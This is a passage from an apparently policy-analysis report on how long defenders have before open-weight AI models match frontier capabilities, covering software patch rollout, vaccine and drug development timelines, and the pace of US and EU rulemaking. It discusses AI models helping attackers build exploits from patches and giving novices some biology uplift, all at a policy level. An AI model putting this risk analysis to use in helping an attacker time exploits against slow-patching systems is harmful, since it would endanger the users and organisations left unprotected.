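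However, attackers still have to turn an exploit into a successful attack, and frequent updates add to their costs. Against a browser that updates every week, an attacker at Epoch's price might have to spend about $1,000 a week just to keep a working exploit. That would discourage some petty criminals, but it is little money for a ransomware gang or an intelligence service.

Fixing more flaws also gives attackers more patches to study. Antipov reports that since Mozilla began using frontier models in February, it has released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Many of those fixes were for flaws that attackers might not have found themselves. Mozilla has already seen signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit some flaws that stronger models found first. People who are slow to install fixes therefore remain at risk, despite the work Glasswing's partners did to clear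 old flaws.

Keeping technical details secret helps less than it did. Anthropic usually waits 45 days before publishing them, two days longer than Verizon's median time for a full repair. That wait is useful when attackers need the details. But if a model can work out an attack from the patch within two days, most of the wait offers little protection against someone using that model.

Software makers can change how they release fixes. Mozilla, for example, withholds regression tests, which check that a repaired flaw has not returned, until the fix is out, because the tests can show how to trigger the flaw. It also keeps its reports on security bugs private until most users have updated. At the end of October it announced that it also plans to avoid publishing fixes for different layers of Firefox's defences at the same time. An attacker who learned of a flaw in the first layer from a patch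 would then have to find a way through the second without a patch to help. Antipov says Mozilla has not announced a date for this change, which requires coordinating several development processes. Mozilla does not want it to slow down fixes.

Makers can also build a remote off switch into a risky feature. In 2019 Apple used one to disable group calls in FaceTime after a serious flaw let callers listen in on other people. Silvanovich explains that makers can test the program with the feature off beforehand, so they don't have to rush out untested code. Meta has gone further by putting two versions of its video-calling library in one program, so that it can switch between them quickly. These methods work for a small number of urgent flaws, but a maker could not switch off something different for every fix in a release with hundreds of them. Makers also have to build these switches before an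 emergency.

That preparation is a good use of the lag. Xiao and colleagues published their results on 8 June, 81 days before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. A software maker that started changing its release process after reading the study had less than three months before the weights came out, plus whatever time attackers needed to put the model to work. Xiao and colleagues recommend reducing the number of bugs as the more lasting solution, for example by using safer programming languages, but say that makers should deploy patches faster in the meantime.

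### Installation in 3, 7 and 18 months

The table shows how far installation would get if a fix came out on the first day of each window. The company-network figures assume that CISA lists the flaw on the same day and that the long tail stays at 9 per cent. The equipment figures assume one maintenance stop a year, with the stops spread evenly over the calendar.

| Systems | Exposed after 3 months | After 7 months | After 18 months |
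|---|---|---|---|
| Self-updating browsers | Few | Few | Few |
| Office computers on Autopatch | Few | Few | Few |
| Company networks | 9 to 35% | About 9% | About 9% |
| Equipment with one stop a year | 75% | 42% | None, if a fix exists for every device |

Three months is enough time for browsers and well-managed office computers to install a fix that already exists. It is too short if maintainers take the conventional 90 days to repair a flaw, because users would receive the fix just as the three months ended. Developers may also be able to change their release process in about that time. Mozilla moved to weekly updates within about three and a half months of Firefox 148's release, though it already had a capable security team and an automatic update system.

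If the lag is seven months, the same 90-day repair leaves about four months for installation. Most company computers could get the fix by then, but two thirds of the equipment that is shut down only once a year would still lack it. A software maker would also have time for larger changes. Mozilla had halved its release cycle by September, about five months after the Mythos Preview announcement, but its plan to separate fixes by layer still had no date after almost seven months.

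Every yearly maintenance stop happens at least once in 18 months, so most of the equipment that can receive a fix should have it by then. The extra time helps company networks much less. Abbasi's figures imply that the share of catalogue cases still open after four weeks fell from about 45 per cent in the first of the four years to 35 per cent in 2025. At that average rate, another 18 months would lower it to about 30 per cent, while an attacker with GLM-5.3 might need two days. Automatic updates could make installation considerably faster, but an organisation can use them only on machines it is willing to restart at short notice.

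## Vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures

Once a software fix exists, a well-run computer can have it within days, but a new vaccine takes much longer. The COVID-19 vaccines were developed faster than any before them, and the first authorisation based on a large trial still came almost eleven months after the virus's genome was available. That is longer than the seven-month window, and the developers could not begin until they had the genome.

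### When the biological clock started

It is fairly easy to tell when a dangerous hacking ability first appeared, because a company can let a model attack test software and publish the result. Nobody can responsibly run such a test with a biological weapon, so developers set a threshold in advance and judge from indirect evidence whether a model has reached it.

OpenAI rates a model's biological ability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. On 17 July 2025, ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user, became the first product OpenAI treated as High. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the product had crossed the threshold, and acted as a precaution. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Opus 4 two months earlier. An OpenAI document on a still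 earlier product had described the company's models as "on the cusp" of giving novices this kind of help. Toner, who thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, cited that document.

Under Anthropic's thresholds, a model has "CB-1" abilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. It has "CB-2" abilities if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new kind of weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-funded attackers. It classified Opus 5 the same way in July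 and Mythos 5.1 in September.

The September judgement rests largely on the opinions of experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help. They scored that help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic reports that the biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any of its models a 4. The company's own science fellows also tried to design a new or more dangerous agent, but their plans were only marginally feasible. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others built on them.

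MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that the panels may have included fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. Two of those three found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it a zero, so replacing one of them could have changed the chemistry result considerably.

If Anthropic is right, the lag has not yet begun for new kinds of weapons. July 2025 is a reasonable starting date for help to novices with known pathogens, but a cautious one, because neither company claimed to have shown that its model could give such help.

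### What novices managed in a laboratory

Tests of knowledge suggest that models overtook human experts some time ago. In April 2026 SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, gave GPT-5.5 a test of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. GPT-5.5 got 52 per cent right, more than any human expert who had taken the test. But good advice may be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

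Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience the use of a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The participants received training only in safety and the use of AI models. They had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

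Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped. In planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed that 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would succeed. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial would have missed a doubling of the odds about two times in three. About 69 per cent of the AI group managed to grow cells, against 55 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before failing. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.7 to 2.6.

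Participants struggled to get accurate answers from the models on the most technical task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial was also easier than a real attempt would be, because the organisers supplied the materials and equipment and let participants do the tasks separately. However, models have since improved, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

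OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in the middle of this trial, so it took its precaution in the same summer as the best evidence that models did not yet help novices much with practical work. If the dangerous ability appeared after July 2025, defenders who took the warning seriously had a head start, and *s* in the formula for the usable window is negative for them.

The end of the window is just as uncertain, since nobody has measured the open-weight lag for dangerous biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 and put it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which were of a kind useful for both medicine and weapons. GLM-5.2 came out eleven months after ChatGPT agent. If SaferAI is right,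 an open-weight model had probably matched ChatGPT agent's knowledge of biology by then, perhaps well before.

Developers have also begun to test such models in trials with people. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3 to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. They did no laboratory work. Anyone can already download Kimi K3, so the trial was meant to measure how much releasing Beam would add to the existing risk. It could not measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Reflection calls the trial one piece of evidence among several because it covered only one pathogen. The company says it has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

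### From a new disease to a vaccine

A new vaccine usually takes about ten years to develop. Before 2020, the fastest was the mumps vaccine, which took about four years. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took 342 days from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation in the United States. The usual times in the table are rough conventional figures.

| Stage | Usual time | Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | Days |
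|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a design | Months to years | 11 to 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| Making a first batch and early animal tests | 1 to 3 years | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Trials in people | 5 to 10 years | 16 March to 30 November | 259 |
| Decision by the US regulator | 8 to 12 months | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

Before any of this, somebody has to notice an unusual illness, take samples and identify the cause. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus about a month after the first known patients fell ill. With the genome, vaccine designers can choose which part of the virus the immune system should learn to recognise. Laboratories can also design a diagnostic test, and the World Health Organization published instructions for one on 13 January 2020. Supply can still be delayed after a test is designed. In February, the first kits that the US government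 sent to local laboratories were faulty, and widespread testing there started weeks late.

Trials in people took three quarters of the 342 days. The first phase checks safety and dose in a few dozen volunteers, and the second does so in hundreds. In the third phase, tens of thousands of people get either the vaccine or a placebo, and the researchers wait until enough of them have caught the disease. In the trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, 170 people caught Covid-19, of whom 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. The two groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented about 95 per cent of cases (1 − 8/162).

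The length of such a trial depends on how common the disease is. If COVID-19 had been a tenth as common in 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech would have needed ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long to see the same number of cases. Nobody can run such a trial for smallpox, which no longer exists outside two high-security laboratories. In these cases the US regulator can approve a product based on animal experiments, as long as it is safe in people, as it did with the smallpox drug tecovirimat in 2018. When doctors later gave tecovirimat to patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo with mpox, a related disease, their sores did not heal any faster. Governments may therefore hold drugs for years without knowing how well they work in people.

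The UK was the first country to authorise a COVID-19 vaccine on the basis of a large trial. Its regulator approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the virus's genome was published. Russia and China had started using vaccines earlier, before they had results from large trials.

An authorised vaccine still has to reach people, and in many places distribution took longer than the trials. Half of all Americans were fully vaccinated by about 6 August 2021, nearly 19 months after the genome was published. Half of the world's population was fully vaccinated by January 2022, two years after publication, but only about one person in ten in the poorest countries had received a first dose by then. With an 18-month window starting at the genome's publication, the residual exposure would have been over 50 per cent in the United States, which had bought more vaccine than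 it could use, and far higher in most of Africa.

Drugs varied much more than vaccines in how long they took to reach patients. Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that hospitals already stocked, came into use within half a year of the genome's publication, after a British trial showed in June 2020 that it reduced deaths among the sickest patients. The trial had enrolled its first patient 89 days earlier. The first treatment with laboratory-made antibodies got US authorisation in November 2020, ten months after the genome. Pfizer's new antiviral pill, Paxlovid, was authorised in December 2021, more than 23 months after the genome.

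### Why the vaccines came so quickly

Designers could settle on a vaccine in two days because researchers had already solved most of the problem for related viruses. They had learned from the outbreaks of SARS from 2002 and MERS from 2012, both caused by coronaviruses, that the immune system should target the spike protein on the virus's surface. But the spike changes shape easily, and antibodies that fit the wrong shape work less well. In 2017 a team working on MERS published a way to lock that virus's spike in the right shape by changing two of its amino acids. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used the same two changes in their COVID-19 vaccines.

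Both also used messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The vaccine delivers instructions for the spike, and the recipient's cells make it. Researchers had found in 2005 how to keep the body from reacting violently to such molecules, and in 2018 regulators had approved the first drug wrapped in fatty particles like those in the vaccine. Moderna had already tested messenger RNA vaccines against influenza in people. To make one for a new virus, it mostly had to change the instructions.

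Governments also paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so stages that normally follow one another could overlap. Because the disease was so widespread, the large trials had enough cases to assess the vaccines within four months of starting.

The 342 days therefore came after about fifteen years of preparation, little of it aimed at this particular virus. A vaccine against a pathogen from a family that researchers have neglected would probably take much longer. Better tools, including AI for designing drugs and vaccines, could speed up some stages, but designing Moderna's vaccine took only two days, so faster design could have saved at most that.

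### Known and unknown pathogens

A software flaw exists before anyone exploits it, so Mozilla could search Firefox in April 2026 and fix flaws that an attacker might have used in September. But developers cannot finish a vaccine against a pathogen that does not exist yet, because they would not know what to target and could not test whether the vaccine worked.

This matters less for known pathogens, because governments can stockpile finished products against them. The United States says it has enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold also concerns known pathogens, so defenders can prepare most completely for the danger that came first, help for novices with existing kinds of weapons. They could still fail to prepare in time. A government with no approved product to buy faces the whole process described above, and may have to rely on animal experiments for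 evidence that the product works.

Defence against new pathogens, the CB-2 case, has to happen in two steps. Before an attack, defenders can build the capacity to respond. After it, they still need time to identify the pathogen and to develop, make and distribute a countermeasure. The open-weight lag can help only with the first step. Preparing well during the lag shortens the second step, but people remain unprotected until the countermeasure reaches them.

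Two outbreaks in Uganda show how much time such preparation can save. Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus, on 20 September 2022. No approved vaccine existed, and doses of an experimental one reached the country 79 days later. By then the last patient had left hospital, so researchers could not test it. When the virus returned in January 2025, doses and a trial plan were ready in the country, and vaccination began four days after the government declared the outbreak.

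### The 100 Days Mission

The most ambitious plan to shorten the response is the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments took up in 2021. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, a temporary body, tracks its progress. According to the Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), three things should exist by day 100: an accurate rapid test that doctors can use at the bedside, an initial drug treatment that has emergency authorisation and is ready to use, and a vaccine that has emergency authorisation and is ready for large-scale production.

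The secretariat sometimes counts the days from when a threat is identified and sometimes from when it is declared. In 2020, for example, the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January, 19 days after the genome was published. Counted from the genome's publication, day 100 would have been 20 April, when Moderna had been testing its vaccine in people for five weeks.

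Vaccinating people would still take months after day 100. In the US, it took 238 days from the first authorisation of a vaccine until half the population had a full course. At that pace, if regulators had authorised a vaccine on day 100, half of Americans would have been fully vaccinated after 338 days, or about eleven months. This is optimistic, because manufacturers had already been building up production for months by the actual authorisation in December 2020. Still, it would have been almost eight months sooner than in reality, and the secretariat thinks that countermeasures within 100 days might have saved millions of lives.

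To be ready in 100 days, developers need most of the work done before an outbreak starts. This work includes developing platform technologies, which are standard methods of making a vaccine or drug that developers can adapt to a new pathogen, as Moderna did. It also includes preparing vaccine candidates for each of the main virus families, setting up trial networks, agreeing with regulators on what evidence they need, and building factories in more parts of the world. Funders have to agree beforehand what event will trigger emergency funding. Developers of tests also need samples of the pathogen. In January 2026, governments were still negotiating the rules for sharing samples under the pandemic agreement they had adopted in May 2025.

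In January 2026, the secretariat judged that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Over the previous year, only three vaccine candidates for the diseases it tracks had moved to a later phase of testing. Candidates against Ebola and Rift Valley fever had reached phase 2, and one against mpox had reached phase 3. The secretariat's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* reports that most candidates are stuck in phase 1 and identifies drugs as a critical gap, with less money and fewer candidates than before. The secretariat's main remedy is a coalition to develop antiviral drugs, which was due to start work on two virus families in 2026 but had little money.

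Nine African countries now have medicines regulators that meet the World Health Organization's standard for a stable and effective system, and several manufacturers in Africa are expanding their capacity to make vaccines and antibodies. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat does not think these gains make up for the loss of funding elsewhere.

Research funding for COVID-19 fell by 18 per cent in the 2024 financial year, to $1.5 billion, and funding for the other priority diseases fell by 29 per cent. H5N1 bird flu, which has infected US poultry and dairy cattle and occasionally people, received about $50 million, roughly as much as SARS and MERS research received before COVID-19. A few diseases, including mpox and Rift Valley fever, received more than the year before, though only after large cuts in 2023. Funding for platform technologies also rose by $150 million, or 21 per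 cent.

These figures predate the largest cuts. The US government was the biggest funder for ten of the 13 diseases, and in 2025 it closed a programme for better COVID-19 vaccines and a network of research centres for antiviral drugs. In August 2025 BARDA, the US agency that pays for the development of countermeasures, also ended 22 projects on messenger RNA, the technology behind the fastest vaccines ever made. The projects had a listed value of $500 million, but the saving is probably smaller because that sum seems to be the most the contracts could have cost. BARDA ended them the month after OpenAI's first warning about ChatGPT agent, so by the cautious starting date the cuts came in the first weeks of the biological window.

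### Capacity that can exist before the pathogen

Prototype vaccines take the longest to build up. Each one targets one member of a virus family, so that designers can adapt it when a related virus appears. For coronaviruses, five years passed between the discovery of MERS in 2012 and the publication of a method for stabilising its spike protein, and by then nobody had completed a large human trial of any coronavirus vaccine.

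A vaccine factory can start production sooner if the building and staff already exist. In September 2020 BioNTech announced that it would buy a working plant in Marburg, Germany, and it began making messenger RNA there in February 2021, less than five months later. In Rwanda, BioNTech started from an empty site in June 2022 and opened its plant in December 2023, almost 18 months later. It had not yet begun to make vaccine there, because it still had to install equipment and show that the process was reliable.

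Governments can fill a stockpile quickly if manufacturers already make the product, but they also have to maintain it. Doses and respirators expire, and governments lose interest. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the US government gave out most of the N95 respirators, masks that filter out fine particles, in its national stockpile. It had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived more than ten years later.

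Surveillance can help detect outbreaks sooner. By September 2020, about eight months after the virus's genome was published, the Netherlands was testing sewage from all of its more than 300 treatment plants for COVID-19. Such tests detect only known viruses. To find an unknown one, laboratories have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and pick out what is unusual, which costs more and produces results that are harder to interpret. Sequencing capacity does not guarantee fast detection either. The UK had one of the largest sequencing programmes in the world in 2020, yet the government announced the faster-spreading Alpha variant on 14 December, 85 days after the earliest known samples were taken.

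Unlike vaccines, masks and clean air work against almost any pathogen that spreads through the air, including one nobody has seen before, so defenders can have them ready in advance. Factories can also expand mask production quickly. Taiwan used new machines and government money to go from just under 2 million surgical masks a day in late January 2020 to more than 10 million by the end of March. Surgical masks protect the wearer less well than respirators, which are harder to make. A portable air filter starts to help on the day somebody plugs it in, but better ventilation often requires building work. There is no good measurement of how long it takes to improve the air in a whole country's schools, hospitals and offices.

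Masks and filters also allow more time for a vaccine to arrive. Suppose an outbreak starts with ten new cases a week, and that number doubles every week. After 100 days it has doubled about 14 times, to some 200,000 new cases a week. If masks and filters slow the doubling to once every two weeks, there are about 1,400 new cases a week by then. The doubling times are invented, and a real outbreak would not grow so evenly, but the example shows why a fairly modest reduction in spread from the first day can matter as much as getting a vaccine a few months sooner.

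### Countermeasures in 3, 7 and 18 months

In three months, a government could order respirators, filters, antibiotics and existing vaccines, and a country with the right industry could multiply its output of simple masks. A government could also place experimental doses and trial plans in countries at risk, if the doses already exist. No new vaccine or drug has come close to completion in that time. A hospital network can test an existing drug in about three months, as the dexamethasone trial did, but only during an outbreak, because it needs patients.

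If a country moved as fast as the Netherlands and added treatment plants at a steady pace, it could monitor sewage for known pathogens at most of its plants within seven months and at all of them within eight. A company could convert a suitable factory within seven months. Moderna's vaccine started its phase 3 trial after six and a half months, so a vaccine for a known and well-studied virus would reach about the same point in seven, given similar funding. If the disease were not circulating, the phase 3 trial could not go ahead, and developers could add at most animal data and a stock of unlicensed doses.

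In 18 months, a vaccine like the ones against COVID-19 could go from genome to authorisation and a rich country could vaccinate nearly half of its people, but only if the pathogen is known on the first day and belongs to a family that researchers have already studied. A new antiviral pill developed at the pace of Paxlovid would still be unfinished. A factory started on an empty site would be incomplete, with walls and some equipment. Prototype vaccines for neglected virus families would have barely reached their first trials in people, unless somebody had started work on them years earlier.

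Eighteen months from OpenAI's announcement of 17 July 2025 ends on 17 January 2027. The secretariat that tracks the 100 Days Mission is due to close two months later, and in January 2026 it was still looking for someone to take over its scorecard.

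## Rules and technical standards

Rules can spread a defence to people who would not have adopted it on their own, and technical standards can make it easier for them to adopt. A hospital that keeps putting off security updates may install them once a law requires it to. A laboratory that buys synthetic DNA from the cheapest seller may choose a more careful one if its funding depends on it. But somebody has to write the rule first, and the defence time runs until people comply, which usually takes years for an ordinary US regulation.

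### How a US regulation comes about

Federal rulemaking often starts when Congress passes a law requiring an agency to regulate something. The agency studies the problem, drafts a rule and estimates its costs and benefits. If the rule is important enough, a White House unit called the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the draft. The agency then publishes a proposal, and anyone may comment on it. After considering the comments, the agency revises the rule, sends it back to OIRA and publishes the final version.

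Even then, companies do not have to comply at once. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) explains that a rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. For a major rule, roughly one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year, the delay is 60 days. The agency issuing the rule can set a later date for compliance.

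Estimates of how long rulemaking takes depend heavily on when the count starts. In an older review of 16 rules, GAO found an average of about four years and a range from one year to nearly 14. Public Citizen, a campaign group that favours stronger regulation, counts from the day an agency first lists a planned rule in the government's regulatory agenda. For rules with large economic effects, it found an average of about two and a half years, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Some agencies ask for views in an advance notice before they have a proposal. Rules with large economic effects that went through this extra step took 4.4 years, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*. Safety+Health's *Public Citizen* reports that the workplace safety agency needed an average of 12 years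 for such rules, and more than 19 for one on silica dust.

The libertarian Cato Institute thinks a few extreme cases have given rulemaking a worse reputation than it deserves. Its paper *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median time of 401 days from proposal to final rule, and 46 per cent of the rules it counted took less than a year. Both sets of figures can be right, because Cato leaves out the work before the proposal and a median doesn't show how long the slowest rules take. On Cato's figures, a major rule would typically take effect about 15 months after its proposal, including the 60-day delay. That could happen within an 18-month window if the agency had a proposal ready in the first three months.

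Agencies seldom start that quickly. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) found that the aviation regulator began work within two years on most of the rules that Congress or safety investigators had called for. In the formula for the usable window, that is a very long *s*.

A finished rule may not last, either. Opponents can ask a court to suspend it, and Congress has a special procedure for repealing recent rules. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Rules Took Years to Craft…* looked at 15 rules that Congress repealed this way. Many had taken years to prepare, and the repeals took 48 days on average.

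### The rule on reporting cyberattacks

In March 2022, ten months after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The act requires organisations that run critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. With early reports, CISA could recognise a new attack campaign and warn the next likely victims. But the requirement does not apply until CISA issues a final rule, which it had not done by mid-November 2026.

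| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2022 | President Biden signed CIRCIA |
| 4 April 2024 | CISA published its proposal, three weeks after the legal deadline |
| 3 July 2024 | The comment period closed after a 30-day extension |
| October 2025 | CISA missed the legal deadline for the final rule |
| May 2026 | CISA missed its own new target |
| June 2026 | CISA held public meetings planned for March and April |
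| September 2026 | CISA missed another target |
| 1 October 2026 | CISA sent the final rule to OIRA |
| 11 November 2026 | OIRA was still reviewing it |

Most of these dates come from Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* gives the comment period dates. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

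CISA's missed deadlines account for only part of the delay. According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), Congress gave CISA two years to write a proposal and another 18 months to finish the rule. Even if CISA had met both deadlines, the rule would have taken three and a half years, more than twice the longest test window.

The rule is also unusually broad. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Many commenters wanted lighter duties, clearer definitions and less overlap with reports they already had to send to other agencies. These requests are reasonable, since filling in several forms would take a hospital's time away from dealing with an attack. CISA planned public meetings to hear more,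 but postponed them when its parent department's approved funding ran out. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) expected that lapse to delay the final rule as well. More than 1,200 people took part in the meetings when they were held. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) warned that CISA could still reopen the formal comment period.

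During the Mythos window, from 7 April to 28 August 2026, CISA missed its May target, held its meetings and set a new date. In November it introduced a better reporting form, but organisations outside the federal government can still choose whether to use it.

### Legislation on AI

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2023, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the negotiations, and the final law included rules for general-purpose models that the proposal had lacked. Those rules have applied since August 2025. They require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights.

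The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or AI that controls a medical device, take much longer. Most were due to start in August 2026 and the rest a year later. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet safety laws. The last duties are now due to start more than seven years after the proposal.

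The postponement happened partly because the technical standards were late. The Act sets out in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve, and companies need standards to know how to test for it. European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. The postponement took eight months to go from proposal to law, far less time than the EU had taken to agree on the duties.

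US states can be faster. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect three months later. It requires large developers of advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, but the audits it requires do not begin until 2028, about a year and a half later. The difference makes sense because several large developers already had safety plans, while an audit requires qualified auditors and an agreed method. Both states would find it hard to enforce their laws against a foreign company that posts a model's weights online.

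### Orders that take effect in days or weeks

Governments can act much faster when they already have the legal power to give orders. Twenty days after the Colonial attack, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which also oversees pipeline security, ordered the owners of about 100 critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA. CIRCIA, which will impose much the same duty on thousands of times as many organisations, has taken more than 80 times as long.

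TSA could move so quickly because it can issue emergency security directives without inviting comments first. That speed caused problems later, when pipeline companies complained that a second directive, from July 2021, demanded measures that did not suit industrial equipment. TSA rewrote that directive a year after issuing it. The directives also expire unless TSA renews them. TSA did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024, three and a half years after the attack.

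CISA has a similar power over the federal government. Its *BOD 19-02* defines a binding operational directive as a compulsory instruction to federal agencies for protecting their information systems. The power does not cover national security systems or private companies. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued BOD 26-04, which sets deadlines for fixing flaws. In its notice, CISA (2026) said that AI may leave defenders less time between a patch's release and an attack.

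An agency has to ask four questions about each flaw: whether outsiders can reach the affected system over the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether a successful attack would give full control of the software. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out how the answers determine the deadline.

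| Questions answered "yes" | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days (60 if the two are automation and full control) |
| Only the catalogue | 14 days |
| Only internet access, or only automation | 60 days |
| Only full control, or none | The system's next major upgrade |

Federal deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). CISA tried the new system on one agency's flaws and found that 1 per cent would need a fix within three days, while more than 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. It hopes agencies will use the time they save on minor flaws to fix dangerous ones faster, which would address the shortage of capacity as well as time. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can already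 meet a three-day deadline.

CISA issued the directive about two months after the Mythos Preview announcement, which is quick for a government. Agencies then had 180 days to prepare, so the deadlines did not fully apply until 7 December 2026, eight months after the announcement. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available to anyone for 101 days.

CISA was already setting three-day deadlines before December. On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs up to 70 per cent of websites, released a fix for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that CISA added the flaws to its catalogue on 26 October and gave agencies until 29 October, three days after the listing and eight days after the fix.

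Attacks began before the listing. Cloudflare's chief executive said the company saw thousands of attempts in the hours before the public announcement and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. Agencies may still have been in time, because the security company CrowdStrike had seen only probing and failed attacks by 23 October. The company thought attackers would have to adapt their code to each target's setup.

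Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the directive's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and says CISA's guidance does not cover flaws for which no patch exists. It also says the directive does not bind contractors, though agencies have to check that their contracts allow them to comply. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, sets matching rules for the companies that sell them, starting on the same date. Under the previous directive, from 2021, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek. For other organisations, including hospitals and power companies, the directive is only advice. Those organisations had fully fixed about a quarter of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025.

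### Skipping the comments

An agency can bind private organisations quickly by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. The agency needs a good reason, such as an emergency that makes waiting harmful. Agencies issued many such rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. The US Government Accountability Office counted 45 major rules issued without a prior proposal in 2020 and 24 in 2021, compared with ten at most in an ordinary year. The US health department declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020 and in April used this route to make temporary changes to the Medicare and Medicaid insurance programmes.

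Agencies provided information about costs and benefits for only 18 of 55 interim rules for COVID-19 (33 per cent), compared with 93 per cent of the interim rules from before and after the emergency. They asked for comments on nearly all the interim rules GAO studied, but 55 per cent never led to a final rule in which the agency could explain what it had done with the comments.

It is also unclear how well the pandemic experience would apply to a costly new duty. Thirty of the 55 rules dealt with loans to small businesses, which few people challenge in court. Emergency rules that imposed a burden met more legal opposition. In January 2022 the US Supreme Court blocked a rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested, but allowed a vaccination rule for health workers.

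A similar dispute arose over cybersecurity at water utilities. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of public water systems. It called this an interpretation of existing rules, so it did not ask for public comments. Three states sued, a court suspended the measure in July, and the agency withdrew it in October. Seven months after the announcement, the utilities had no new duty, and the agency would have had to start again to impose one.

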